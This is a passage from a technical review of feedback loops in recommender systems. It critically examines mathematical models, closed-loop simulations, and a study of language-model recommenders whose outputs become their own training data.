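A larger problem with this remedy is that Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category. Even if a video app gains clips at a steady rate, it gains categories more slowly. If watching one anime clip strengthens interest in anime generally, a supply of new anime clips won't help.

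### Preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues criticise the earlier model for leaving out the way real recommenders generalise from one clip to similar ones. They analyse matrix factorisation, a common embedding method that represents the user by a vector u and each item by a vector x. An item's score is s = u·x, and the predicted probability of a like is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The system picks items at random with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so when β is high it nearly always shows the top-scoring items. After each reaction, it adjusts u to improve its predictions.

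The key assumption concerns the user, whose true probability of liking an item is

π = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) ≈ 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to recommendations, and α is a scaling factor that keeps π between 0 and 1. Under the formula, people like positively scored items more than the system predicts, and negatively scored items less. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 83%. At a score of 2, the gap is about half a percentage point, because people with firm tastes change little.

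Whenever the system raises a positive score to match the extra likes, the true probability of a like rises above the predicted one again. The team proved that if the item vectors span every dimension of the feature space, the only resting point is u = 0, where the system predicts a 50% chance of a like for every item. From any other start, u gets longer at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated and equally scaled, every non-zero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero, which is called preference amplification.

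Growth in scores leads to narrowing because selection depends on the differences between them. If two items' scores both grow by 10%, the odds of showing one rather than the other are raised to the power 1.1, as in the opening recurrence with b = 1.1. Growth slows as tastes become firm, and the proof gives no rate.

Because items in the model share features, showing ordinary items can make the system more likely to show problematic items with similar features, which cannot happen when items are independent. In simulations where between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue was problematic and the user's starting tastes matched those items, the probability of showing them kept rising even when they were very rare. Slower updates of u reduced the effect, so here too, a system that follows current taste more closely amplifies that taste faster.

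The weak point is the formula for the user, which defines true taste in terms of the system's own prediction. If an engineer reset u to zero without showing the user anything, the user would immediately have a 50% chance of liking every item. The theorem therefore describes people whose taste is always slightly ahead of the system's estimate. The paper's experiment on Facebook users tested a remedy, not whether people behave this way.

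### Confirmation bias

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, put the reinforcement into how people respond. Let m be the match between a user and an item, from −1 to 1. The probability of positive feedback is

(1 + m)^β / ((1 + m)^β + (1 − m)^β) + ε/2

In this model, β is the strength of confirmation bias and ε is general leniency. Without leniency, the formula is the opening recurrence with x = (1 + m)/2 and b = β, applied to reactions instead of exposure. An item with a match of 0.2 then gets positive feedback 60% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 5, the default in the experiments. The system moves the user's vector towards items that got positive feedback and away from the others. Another setting mixes in the tastes of the user's social contacts.

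Tang and colleagues write that homogenisation and a loss of diversity "will inevitably occur", but their proofs cover a narrower case. They assume no leniency and no social influence, and they replace the curved formulas with straight-line approximations, which are accurate only for weak matches and weak personalisation. Under these assumptions, the user's score for each category is multiplied at every step by

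1 + ηβn/m*

where n is the number of items in the category, m* is the number in the whole catalogue and η is the learning rate. Scores for large categories therefore move fastest.

The homogenisation result applies only to pairs of users who already share a strong enough like or dislike in one category. The proof that the effect lasts also requires that category to be the largest. If one user likes the largest category and another dislikes it, the same multiplication drives them apart, which could produce polarised exposure. The measure of similarity also increases when the users' vectors get longer without pointing in more similar directions.

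The proof that category entropy falls works only if the categories whose scores rise fastest are those that already get the most exposure, which is not always true. Suppose 90 of 100 items belong to a category that the user dislikes and 10 to one that the user likes equally strongly. With weak personalisation (the model's ranking parameter set to 1), the disliked category still gets 69% of the exposure because it is so large. As the system learns, that share falls towards half, so entropy rises before it falls. The paper's simulations did show falling entropy on data from two review sites, but the theorem does not support the claim that entropy "inevitably" falls.

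Tang and colleagues also give a condition under which the model stabilises. Their proof omits the term that carries a user's current taste over to the next step, so it does not establish the result for the model as they define it.

### Models with moderate or stable outcomes

Opinions cannot grow without bound if people keep some attachment to their original views. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinion, the current opinion and the latest article's position, which is either −1 or 1. The reader is more likely to click articles close to their own opinion. The recommender usually shows whichever side has had the higher click rate, and shows the other side with probability ε.

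Take a reader who starts at 0.2, with equal weights on the initial opinion and the latest article, and suppose the recommender has settled on the positive side. The long-run averages are then:

| Articles from the other side | Opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 50% |

Personalisation makes the reader's opinion more extreme, but the opinion never reaches its limit. Random articles weaken this effect and reduce clicks, partly because a reader with a firmer opinion clicks more readily. Exposure can also be far more lopsided than opinion. In the first row, every article is on one side, while the reader's opinion remains at 0.6.

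Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, give a condition that separates moderate outcomes from extreme ones. In their model, taste moves towards whatever the system shows, in steps that shrink over time. A parameter *a* controls how strongly the recommender exploits its current estimate. If *a* is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ measures the overall size of the item vectors, taste has a single long-run equilibrium, whatever its starting point. When *a* = 0, that equilibrium is the average of all items. When *a* is very large, there can be several equilibria close to individual items, and the starting taste affects which one the user reaches.

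With two items at +1 and −1, the threshold is a = 1. Below it, exposure ends up evenly divided. At a = 2, one item ends up with about 98% of exposure. An even split is still an equilibrium, but any small imbalance grows, so the paper's claim that every equilibrium is stable is false in this example. Near an even split, a has the same effect as b in the opening recurrence, but here the leading item's share levels off below 100%.

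Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume stronger reinforcement. In their model, each item shown moves the user's taste towards it if they like it and away from it if they dislike it, in proportion to how strongly they feel. If the system keeps showing an item the user likes even slightly, their taste converges on that item. With a step size of 0.1, an affinity of 0.1 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match) rises to 0.70 after 24 displays and above 0.99 after 50. A recommender could thus achieve nearly perfect ratings without learning what the user originally wanted. Accuracy and narrowing are therefore linked in a second way, since predictions can become accurate because users' tastes have changed to fit them.

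Yet the same users can keep roughly the tastes they started with. If a system alternates between recommending anime and travel, it pulls a user whose taste lies halfway between them equally in both directions. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mix can keep a user's taste approximately constant, provided that the catalogue is varied enough and the system has or can infer the user's initial taste. Self-reinforcing taste therefore doesn't make narrowing inevitable, though the objective of maximising ratings doesn't favour such a mix.

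Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate many users who like, dislike or ignore posts and watch them for varying lengths of time. Populations that began with neutral opinions were more prone to polarise, while those already polarised did not become more so. Viral posts reduced polarisation, as did neutral posts when the feed offered only a few different stances.

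### What the predictions rest on

The main disagreement is about how exposure changes taste. Repeated exposure could weaken a taste through boredom, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content. Taste may also hardly change. Lankireddy and colleagues show that their recommender learns a fixed taste correctly if there are as many items as feature dimensions. The system then corrects early mistakes because it keeps trying every item and learns from the user's reaction to each one, not from how often it showed the item.

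Platforms cannot easily tell which assumption fits their users because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody observes interest directly. If someone clicks more anime each month, their interest may have grown, or the ranker may have become better at finding anime they would always have liked. Both explanations can produce the same log. Experiments on real users can help separate the two explanations by changing what users see and then testing their tastes outside the feed.

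Most of the theorems also concern one user at a time, so they can predict narrowing but not the other three patterns. Jiang and colleagues assume that users don't affect one another, which is untrue of recommenders that learn from similar users.

Most of the models also leave out how creators respond to users. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) adds creators who adapt their work as users' tastes change. Under certain conditions on how fast each side adapts, the system polarises even if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user. Creators within a cluster make similar things, so users cannot get a varied feed. Random exploration, the remedy in the earlier models, then fails to restore diversity. The theorem does not establish how quickly this would happen.

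## Simulations of conventional recommenders

A closed-loop simulation repeatedly retrains a recommender on the choices simulated users make after seeing its recommendations. Because it includes hundreds or thousands of users, it can show homogenisation and concentration, which most of the mathematical models cannot. Simulations of conventional recommenders also provide a baseline for judging what a language model changes. They mostly measure what users choose rather than what the system shows them, so their evidence about exposure is indirect.

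### Users with fixed tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. If these users began to behave alike, changing tastes could not be the cause, as they could be in the degeneracy models.

Each item has a fixed value to each user, and users can judge on average 98% of that value before choosing. At every step, each user picks one item they have not had before, the one with the highest

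known value × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's position in the recommended list. Position matters a great deal in this formula. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if its known value is more than 6.3 times as high, so the ranking can steer people who know their own tastes almost perfectly. Ten new items also arrive at each step, and the simulation mixes them into the lists at random to represent what people find by other routes.

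The team compared four algorithms: recommending the most popular items, matching items' attributes to the user's past choices (content filtering), using the choices of the user's social contacts (social filtering), and matrix factorisation. For comparison, the team also included a recommender that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that ranked them by their true value to each user. People with similar tastes would choose similar items even with ideal recommendations, so the team counted only the overlap beyond that level as excess homogenisation.

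In one set of simulations, the team trained each algorithm once, after 50 steps. In another, they trained it after ten steps and again at each of the next 90. They paired each user with the user the algorithm represented as most similar, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the pair's past choices. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap kept rising under every algorithm except random ranking, without a matching gain in value for users.

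Under every algorithm, the users who lost the most value compared with ideal recommendations tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users may have minority tastes, which a model with few dimensions represents badly.

Recommenders with similar homogenisation also differed in concentration. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made paired users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation produced a higher Gini coefficient for item consumption. This can happen because the homogenisation measure counts only overlap within each pair, not overlap between pairs. If every pair shares ten items, the measure is the same whether each pair has its own ten or all pairs have the same ten.

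### A result that depends on one line of code

*T-RECS* rebuilt this simulation from the published description, ran 400 trials per algorithm instead of ten, and got similar results. But *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same research group had first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the algorithm's representation of them. In that version, which differed by one line of code among hundreds, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than ideal recommendations did.

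Both results can be correct. Users paired by the algorithm's representation get similar lists even if their tastes differ, because the algorithm treats them alike. Users paired by true taste should choose similar items, but an imperfect algorithm may not recommend similar items to them. The original measure therefore shows that retraining makes users too similar to people whose tastes the algorithm wrongly treats as matching theirs, not that it makes people with similar tastes too similar.

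Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids the problem. Every algorithm except random ranking still raised overlap above the ideal level. The popularity list raised it most and content filtering least. This result is their better evidence for homogenisation across the whole population.

*T-RECS* then added creators who shift their work towards what users have just chosen. Each creator's output narrowed over time under every recommender, even the random one, and most under the popularity list and social filtering. The average distance between what pairs of users consumed rose above its ideal level under all the other recommenders. A greater distance means that users' choices became less alike, although *T-RECS* interprets the rise as homogenisation.

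### Two years of simulated shopping

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) starts from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers. It keeps the dates and sizes of their purchases and simulates what they buy over two years. For each purchase, the customer picks from 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses without recommendations. The recommender retrains every month. The items are kinds of product, such as vitamins, so the study cannot show whether demand concentrates on particular brands or sellers.

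The study compared seven recommenders at adoption rates from 0 to 1. Under most of them, purchases became more concentrated as adoption rose. Concentration was most extreme under LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular items, and all other items stopped selling. The average overlap between customers' purchase histories was 110% higher than with no adoption.

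NeuMF, a neural extension of matrix factorisation, had nearly the opposite effect. At full adoption, the overlap was up to 33% lower, and purchases were about as concentrated as without recommendations. Obscure products sold more under NeuMF, but mostly to customers who had already bought them.

NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven in the usual offline test, with an NDCG@10 of 0.281, against 0.197 for LightGCN and 0.140 for a plain list of bestsellers. In the city simulation by Weng and colleagues, the most accurate algorithm had the worst effect on segregation. Together these results suggest that a recommender's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its effects will be good or bad.

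At higher adoption rates, each customer's purchases were more evenly spread, and the individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% under LightGCN and 35% under NeuMF. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for nearly all of this change. The spread barely changed for the lightest tenth of buyers, and the paper suggests that the recommenders had too little data to represent them well. A platform that looked only at the average would miss that its least active customers got almost none of the added variety.

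These figures compare only the ends of different runs, so they miss the decline in variety that the same group, Barlacchi and colleagues, later found within each run. Their newer study also shows that the effect depends heavily on the catalogue. On Amazon data, three of eight algorithms more than doubled the overlap between users as adoption went from none to full. On Last.fm, where listeners choose among 9,254 artists instead of 1,448 kinds of product, no algorithm raised the overlap by more than about 15%. Concentration grew more and more slowly in both datasets, which suggests that it levels off before a few items account for all choices.

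The rise in overlap over time on Amazon is weaker evidence, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculate overlap from everything customers have ever bought. Two people who keep shopping for two years will come to share more kinds of product even if their habits stay the same. The comparison between adoption rates is more informative, since histories grow equally long in every run. Neither study includes a recommender that trains once and then stays fixed, so neither separates the effect of following recommendations from the effect of retraining.

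### How much the simulated shoppers decide

In both shopping simulations, customers are as likely to follow bad recommendations as good ones. Real customers might start to ignore a recommender that showed everyone the same 20 products, which would weaken the feedback loop. At full adoption, the simulated customers have no tastes of their own and pick from the list at random, with probabilities proportional to the recommender's scores, so the recommender trains on a noisy copy of its own output. The largest effects in these studies occur at full adoption.

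The rule for unaided choices also includes little personal taste. An item's appeal depends on its popularity, a small bonus for rarity and random noise, but not on how well it suits the customer. Personal taste enters only through the options, some of which come from the customer's own past purchases. The formula also gives popularity more weight for customers whose purchases are already concentrated on a few items. This could narrow their choices further even without a recommender, which may help explain why individual variety fell at an adoption rate of zero.

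Changing the assumptions about users can reverse a simulation's conclusion. Winecoff and colleagues discuss a simulation by Aridor and colleagues in which users dislike risk and judge unfamiliar items by their experience of similar ones. Without recommendations, these users narrow their own consumption, and recommendations prevent this. But the recommendations also made users more similar to one another, as in the work of Chaney and colleagues. Across these simulations, homogenisation seems to depend less than narrowing does on how users are assumed to behave.

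Field experiments have had conflicting results. The 2025 shopping study cites one by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, in which recommendations broadened the range of products each person bought but concentrated total sales on fewer products. Weng and colleagues cite one on Spotify that found the reverse.

### Restaurants with limited room

In the simulation of urban food venues by Weng and colleagues, less of the behaviour is simulated. Residents keep the dates and durations of the trips in their GPS records, and only the choice of food venue changes. The simulation also limits recommendations by distance and capacity, which do not apply to films and songs. For each trip, it draws a search radius from the recorded distances that residents travelled to places they had not visited before. It then recommends the 20 highest-ranked venues within that radius that still have room. A venue's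 weekly capacity is 1.5 times the number of visits the same residents made to it in the matching week of the records, and a full venue is not recommended again until the following week.

Other people in the data, between about 65,000 and 291,000 in each metropolitan area, keep their real movements. They count among the people whom residents meet, so sending one resident to a different café changes the mix of people there. Segregation is measured from this mix. It is related to polarised exposure but differs from it, because two groups could receive different recommendations and still meet people of every income.

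Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of venues lost all their simulated visits, largely because of the training window. Each week the recommender retrains on the previous four months and stops recommending any venue that nobody visited in that time. In the main runs, residents follow recommendations on every trip, so a venue that is no longer recommended cannot regain visits.

The comparison with runs trained only once showed that retraining accounts for more than half of this loss. In Boston, retraining raised the share of unvisited venues from 15.1% to 45.8% for the algorithm that recommends a person's usual places. The limits on distance and capacity explain little of the loss, because random choice among the same available venues left only 3% unvisited.

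A venue counts as "unvisited" if none of the simulated residents (4,000 in Boston) went there in the previous three months. It may still have had other customers, so these figures do not predict closures. Fewer venues went unvisited when residents sometimes ignored the recommendations and went where they had gone in real life.

Recommending people's usual places raised segregation by 15 to 21%, and the rise affected all four income groups. In Boston, the segregation score of the lowest-income quarter, already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413. The study infers income from the neighbourhood where a person lives, so it can put some people in the wrong income group. Recommending places that similar people visit, or places where people in general go next, reduced segregation by sending many residents to the same venues. Under these two algorithms, residents' visits overlapped 4.4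 to 6.2 times as much as in the recorded visits. This homogenisation mixed people of different incomes but took customers away from other venues. In all four areas, the algorithm based on similar people left the most venues unvisited.

Losses were greatest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a neighbourhood's activity was associated with 48% lower odds that a venue would go unvisited. The same increase in median income was associated with 8% lower odds, so poorer areas did somewhat worse even at the same level of activity.

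The order of the algorithms by segregation is fairly robust. In Boston, it stayed the same at every capacity tested, including no limit, and for parks and other outdoor venues. Results for concentration are less consistent across settings. LightGCN, which sent all simulated Amazon customers to the same 20 products, left 17.8% of Boston's venues unvisited, fewer than any of the four main algorithms. This may be because distance and capacity prevent a recommender from sending a whole city to the same few venues.

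### Reranking and exposure limits

Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call tail-boost. It reranks the venues by mixing the algorithm's score with a bonus for places that few residents visit:

new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the previous four months. The formula rescales both parts to between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength. For each algorithm, the table shows the strongest setting tested in Boston that reduced offline accuracy by no more than 15%.

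| What the algorithm recommends | NDCG@20 lost | Change in unvisited venues | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places this person visits most | 11.3% | −58.3% | −7.0% |
| Places similar to those visited | 13.7% | −54.3% | −14.2% |
| Places that similar people visit | 13.5% | −75.4% | −3.6% |
| Places where people in general go next | 14.5% | −73.4% | +1.1% |

Each row comes from a single run. The benefit to venues is large and appears even at weak settings. Social mixing improves less and, except under the algorithm that recommends similar places, only at a strong setting. Under the other three algorithms, segregation did not fall at λ = 0.3.

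A reranker might reduce segregation by sending people to venues where they feel out of place. To check this, the study measured the share of each person's venues where at least half the clientele came from that person's own income group. At the settings in the table, this share fell only under the algorithm that recommends similar places, by 7.9%.

A personalised remedy, xQuAD, did much less. It matches each list to the share of less popular places in the person's own history. Its effect on the number of unvisited venues ranged from an 8.7% reduction to a 0.9% increase. Most people's histories contain few less popular places, so the matched lists do too. This is the practical drawback of using past behaviour as the baseline for a fair feed.

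Changing the algorithm may sacrifice less accuracy than reranking its output. When tail-boost reranks the output of the algorithm that recommends usual places, about 19% of Boston's venues go unvisited, the segregation score is about 0.33, and accuracy falls by 11.3%. Switching to recommending similar places, with no reranking, leaves 21% of venues unvisited, gives a segregation score of 0.283, and lowers accuracy by about 4%. Both changes would score worse in an offline test, which measures the lost accuracy but none of the benefits.

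*CORAL* (2026), a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, regulates categories instead of individual items and can work with any recommender. It treats recommendations as a series of decisions subject to a limit on exposure. The method tracks how close a category is to saturation and estimates the risk of exceeding the limit. Because that estimate is uncertain, it uses an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest risk that is plausible given the data so far. It then applies a penalty that depends on how close the category is to saturation. With little data, the bound is well above the estimate, so the method tends to intervene earlier.

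*CORAL* proves results about the size of the risk, recovery within a finite time and long-run performance, and its experiments on real datasets and in simulations agree with them. A limit on categories also covers new items of the same kind, which a cap on individual items does not. But a category limit alone would not stop a few items from taking most of the exposure within each category.

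## Simulations in which language-model recommendations become training data

In *Echoes in the Loop*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) run recommenders that use language models through a closed loop like those described above. Their framework, EchoTrace, adds a system's recommendations to users' histories, then retrains the system on them. They first posted the study in February 2026, and a later version is part of CIKM 2026, an information and knowledge management conference. They conclude that language-model components can "lead to polarized and self-reinforcing exposure patterns over time". Their measurements are good evidence of errors in the models' generated text, but much weaker evidence of polarised exposure.

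### How the loop runs

Park and colleagues split a log of real behaviour at a cutoff date and train the first version of the recommender on everything before it. They divide the time after the cutoff into five cycles of equal length. In each cycle, the system makes recommendations to the people who were active in the real log during that period, and each person gets as many items as they actually consumed. The simulation adds these items to their histories as if they had chosen them, and the system retrains on the enlarged log before the next cycle.

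The real choices after the cutoff therefore determine only when people are active and how much they consume. Nobody in the simulation can reject a recommendation or get bored. The shopping simulations were slightly less extreme, even at full adoption, because customers picked from a list of 20 items, whereas here every recommended item counts as consumed.

A mixing coefficient, α, sets the share of added items that come from recommendations. If a viewer actually watched ten films in one period, α = 1 adds ten recommended films to the viewer's history, while α = 0.5 adds five recommended films and five that the viewer actually watched. The main results use α = 1, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test rather than a realistic condition.

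The simulations used film ratings from MovieLens (2000 to 2003), Amazon data on books (2017) and Yelp data on local businesses (2018). Only people who were active both before and after the cutoff took part in the loop. The table shows how many recommendations A-LLMRec, one of the tested systems, made to them. The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that the totals cover all five periods and that every recommendation entered the log.

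| Dataset | Interactions before the cutoff | Users in the loop | Recommendations | Share of final training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 800,167 | 1,143 | 104,540 | 12% |
| Amazon books | 473,266 | 31,445 | 440,917 | 48% |
| Yelp | 80,217 | 9,102 | 52,027 | 39% |

Even with α = 1, the system never trains only on its own output, because the original log stays in the training data. On MovieLens, about 88% of the final data is still real. Individual histories change much more. A MovieLens user in the loop receives about 91 recommendations on average, while the average real history before the cutoff, across all users, is about 148 films.

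Park and colleagues report that the overall trends were the same with other cutoffs and other numbers of periods.

### The three systems

Each system uses a language model differently. Cold-Item Aug uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to invent choices among items that nobody has clicked, then trains a conventional recommender on those choices. LLMRec uses GPT-4o to write profiles of users and items. A-LLMRec uses a language model to write the recommendations. For some comparisons, the team also ran LightGCN, the conventional recommender that sent all simulated Amazon shoppers to the same 20 products.

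A-LLMRec matters most for the claims about polarisation and self-reinforcement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) built it on SASRec, a conventional sequential recommender, in *Large Language Models meet Collaborative Filtering*. SASRec learns a vector for each item and calculates a vector for each user from that person's history. Small networks translate these vectors into a form that can go into a prompt alongside words. The prompt contains the user's vector, the titles in the user's history and a list of candidate titles, with an item vector after each title. The language model, OPT-6.7B, then writes the title it recommends. Kim and colleagues trained the small networks but left SASRec and the language model unchanged.

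Much of A-LLMRec's accuracy comes from SASRec. In one test, each system had to pick the film a user watched next from 20 candidates. A-LLMRec was correct 62.4% of the time and SASRec alone 61.5%. OPT-6.7B, given the same prompt without the vectors, was correct 1.2% of the time, below the 5% expected from random choice. A-LLMRec is therefore a conventional recommender with a language model attached, and its behaviour in a feedback loop could come from either part.

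### Wrong profiles and invented titles

To measure how often the models make things up, Park and colleagues calculate a fabrication rate:

Fabrication rate = 1 − (generated outputs that match the record) / (all generated outputs)

LLMRec's inferred user profiles can be compared with what people reported about themselves when they joined MovieLens. LLMRec inferred the wrong occupation for 93.2% of users, the wrong age group for 73.7% and the wrong gender for 25.4%. MovieLens has 21 occupation codes, so random guesses would be wrong about 95% of the time. The occupations that the model inferred from people's films were therefore little better than random guesses, but it still added them to the profiles.

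The rate combines two kinds of error. Mislabelling a teacher as an engineer in a profile counts the same as mislabelling a teacher as a film critic, although only "film critic" is missing from the dataset.

The inconsistency rate is how often two runs with identical input give different outputs. On MovieLens it was 15.4% for occupation, 21.1% for age and 1.7% for gender. Together, the two rates imply that at least three quarters of users got the same wrong occupation twice. Such stable errors are more worrying in a feedback loop than random ones, which would partly cancel out over several cycles.

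The invented choices from Cold-Item Aug were also skewed, with a few genres or categories accounting for most of them.

These errors barely changed over the loop's five cycles. Inferred occupations were wrong for 93.4% of MovieLens users in the first period and 93.1% in the last. The share of users the model took to be men rose from 85.9% to 86.8%. Park and colleagues describe this as intensification, but a change of less than one percentage point, reported without a range of uncertainty, is weak evidence that the loop makes stereotypes worse.

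A-LLMRec also recommended items that did not exist, in 4.1% of cases on MovieLens, 7.4% on Amazon books and 13.1% on Yelp, where it invented a restaurant called "BistroChili's". A platform can check each title against its catalogue before showing it, so these inventions are mostly a reliability problem. But if the platform replaced each invented title with the most similar real one, the matching rule would affect exposure by deciding which item users see.

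### Popularity

The popularity gap compares what a system recommends to a user with what the user really consumed:

Popularity gap = (average popularity of recommended items) − (average popularity of consumed items)

An item's popularity is the number of interactions it has in the training data. If the items a person actually chose average 200 interactions and the items recommended to them average 500, the gap is 300.

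In the first period, Cold-Item Aug and LLMRec recommended more popular items than people had chosen for themselves, but A-LLMRec did not. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that off-the-shelf language models often have a weaker popularity bias than conventional recommenders, but can also amplify it.

The result for A-LLMRec may depend heavily on its list of candidates. In the code released for *A-LLMRec*, the list consists of the correct item and 19 random items from the catalogue, and most items in a large catalogue are obscure. Park and colleagues describe the candidates as coming from a conventional recommender, which would make them more popular. In both cases, the popularity of the final recommendations depends partly on how the candidates are chosen, which doesn't involve the language model.

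The gap widened between the first period and the fifth. This fits the idea that a loop concentrates exposure, but it could also result from how popularity is counted. If the count includes recommendations added during the loop, an item recommended to 500 people in the first period has 500 more interactions in the second. Recommending the same items again would then produce a larger gap. Counting popularity only in the original log would avoid this problem.

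### The distance between groups of users

To look for polarisation, Park and colleagues used the vectors that represent users inside each system. They split the users into two groups by applying k-means to the vectors from the last period. K-means is a standard method that puts each vector in the group whose average is nearest. They then followed the same two groups back through the earlier periods. The centroid distance is the straight-line distance between the two groups' average vectors.

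On MovieLens, this distance rose from 3.73 to 9.29 under A-LLMRec. LightGCN showed no comparable trend.

Straight-line distance depends on the scale of the vectors. If every user's vector became 2.5 times as long, the distance between the groups would grow by the same factor, but each user would still have the same neighbours. That increase is almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. Feedback can lengthen vectors, as it does in Kalimeris and colleagues' model of preference amplification. Dividing the distance between the groups by the typical distance within them would remove the effect of scale, but Park and colleagues do not mention doing this.

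Choosing the groups by users' final positions also makes a rising trend more likely to appear. Suppose half the users are at −1 on a line and half at +1 in every period, but retraining reassigns people between the two points at random. The groups in the last period are 2 apart. In an earlier period, the same groups each contain a mixture of people from both points, so the distance between their averages is close to 0. The distance appears to grow from about 0 to 2, although the population is just as divided in every period.

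The same procedure produced no similar rise for LightGCN, which is evidence against the rise being purely an artifact of the procedure. But the procedure would inflate LightGCN's trend less if its vectors change less from one retraining to the next. Choosing the groups in the first period and following them forward would be a simple check.

The method also has to divide users into at least two groups, so Park and colleagues could not test whether the users form a single group. They tried every number of groups from two to ten and chose two because it gave the clearest separation. Under A-LLMRec, the two groups were very unequal in size, so a small number of unusual users could account for much of the distance.

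LightGCN is also not the right comparison for isolating the language model's effect. In the published design of A-LLMRec, the user's vector comes from SASRec, and the language model affects it only through the items that enter the user's history. SASRec and LightGCN learn in different ways, so their vectors could behave differently in a loop even without a language model. Running SASRec alone through the same five periods would show how much of the separation the language model adds.

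### What the two groups saw

Even a real separation between vectors would not establish polarised exposure. Most of Park and colleagues' evidence on exposure suggests that it did not polarise. Under A-LLMRec, the two groups' histories were similar in length and had nearly the same mix of genres, and the system recommended nearly the same mix of popular, middling and obscure items to both groups.

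Under LightGCN, the conventional recommender, the groups differed clearly in both genre and popularity. These measures give stronger evidence of polarised exposure under LightGCN than under the recommender with a language model, although the LightGCN groups may have had different tastes from the start.

Park and colleagues interpret the similarity between A-LLMRec's groups differently. Because neither taste nor popularity explains the separation, they suggest that it comes from the system's reliance on its own earlier recommendations. That is possible, but we would also expect the similarity if the separation came partly from scale or from how the groups were chosen.

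Two groups could receive similar mixes of genre and popularity but different titles. Each might get half comedies and half thrillers without having a single film in common. Comparing the overlap between lists within each group to the overlap across the two groups would detect this. The group gap, calculated from the genres of the recommended items in each period, would show whether the groups' exposure diverged by genre over time.

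### Attention to earlier recommendations

The evidence for self-reinforcement comes from attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier parts of its input when it produces the next token. Park and colleagues identified the item with the highest attention score in each user's history. The attention share is the proportion of users for whom that item was an earlier recommendation rather than a real choice. It was between 86% and 92% across the periods with α = 1, and between 45% and 65% with α = 0.5.

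These figures mean little without a chance baseline, which depends on how much of the user's history is in the prompt. A-LLMRec's released code includes only the last ten items. A MovieLens user who receives 91 recommendations over five periods gets about 18 per period. With α = 1, the last ten items would soon all be recommendations, so the most-attended item would have to be one too. With α = 0.5, about half of the ten would be recommendations.

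The table compares the reported figures with two rough estimates for an average MovieLens user just before the last period. Both estimates assume that every item in the prompt is equally likely to get the most attention.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with the last ten items in the prompt | about 100% | about 50% |
| Chance, with the whole history in the prompt | about 33% | about 17% |
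| Reported by Park and colleagues | 86–92% | 45–65% |

If EchoTrace kept the ten-item limit, the reported shares are close to chance in both conditions and would reflect only the large number of recommendations in the histories, which the experiment's design guarantees. If the prompt contained whole histories, the shares would be far above chance and would need an explanation. Some limit seems likely, because OPT-6.7B can process only about 2,000 tokens at once, and more than 200 film titles would probably not fit alongside the candidates.

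When α = 1, recommended items are also the newest in a history. A model that attends most to items near the end of the list would favour them even if their source had no effect on its attention. Shuffling the history before measuring attention would help separate the effect of position from that of source.

High attention to an item does not establish that the item determined the output either. In *Lost in Sequence*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how much the order of a history affects several recommenders, including A-LLMRec. Training A-LLMRec on shuffled histories changed its success at picking the next item from 20 candidates by −0.3% to +6.3% across three datasets, while SASRec's success fell by 8 to 11%. Shuffling the histories only at recommendation time also had little effect on A-LLMRec.

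The output therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which item is in a particular position. It could still depend on which items the history contains. A more direct test would be to remove the most-attended item, or replace it with one the user really chose, and check whether this changes the recommendation more than doing the same to a random item.

Nearly every user's most-attended item was a recommendation, but a pattern shared by almost all users cannot by itself explain why they divide into two groups. To connect the two findings, Park and colleagues would need to show that reliance on earlier recommendations differs between the groups or leads them to different items.

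### Mixing in real choices

Adding real choices to the loop greatly improved accuracy. On MovieLens with α = 1, A-LLMRec's recall fell by up to 6.19% between the first and fifth periods. With α = 0.5, recall rose by 23.74%, and the hit rate, which usually counts the users with at least one correct recommendation, rose by 4.79%. Bias and fabrication persisted at α = 0.5 but were generally weaker.

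Park and colleagues suggest that real choices partly anchor the system to human behaviour. A simpler explanation is that real choices give the system more recent information about its users, which should help it predict their next choices even if the recommendations in its training data do no harm. With α = 0.5, the system trains on half of people's real choices from the earlier periods, whereas with α = 1 it trains on none made after the cutoff.

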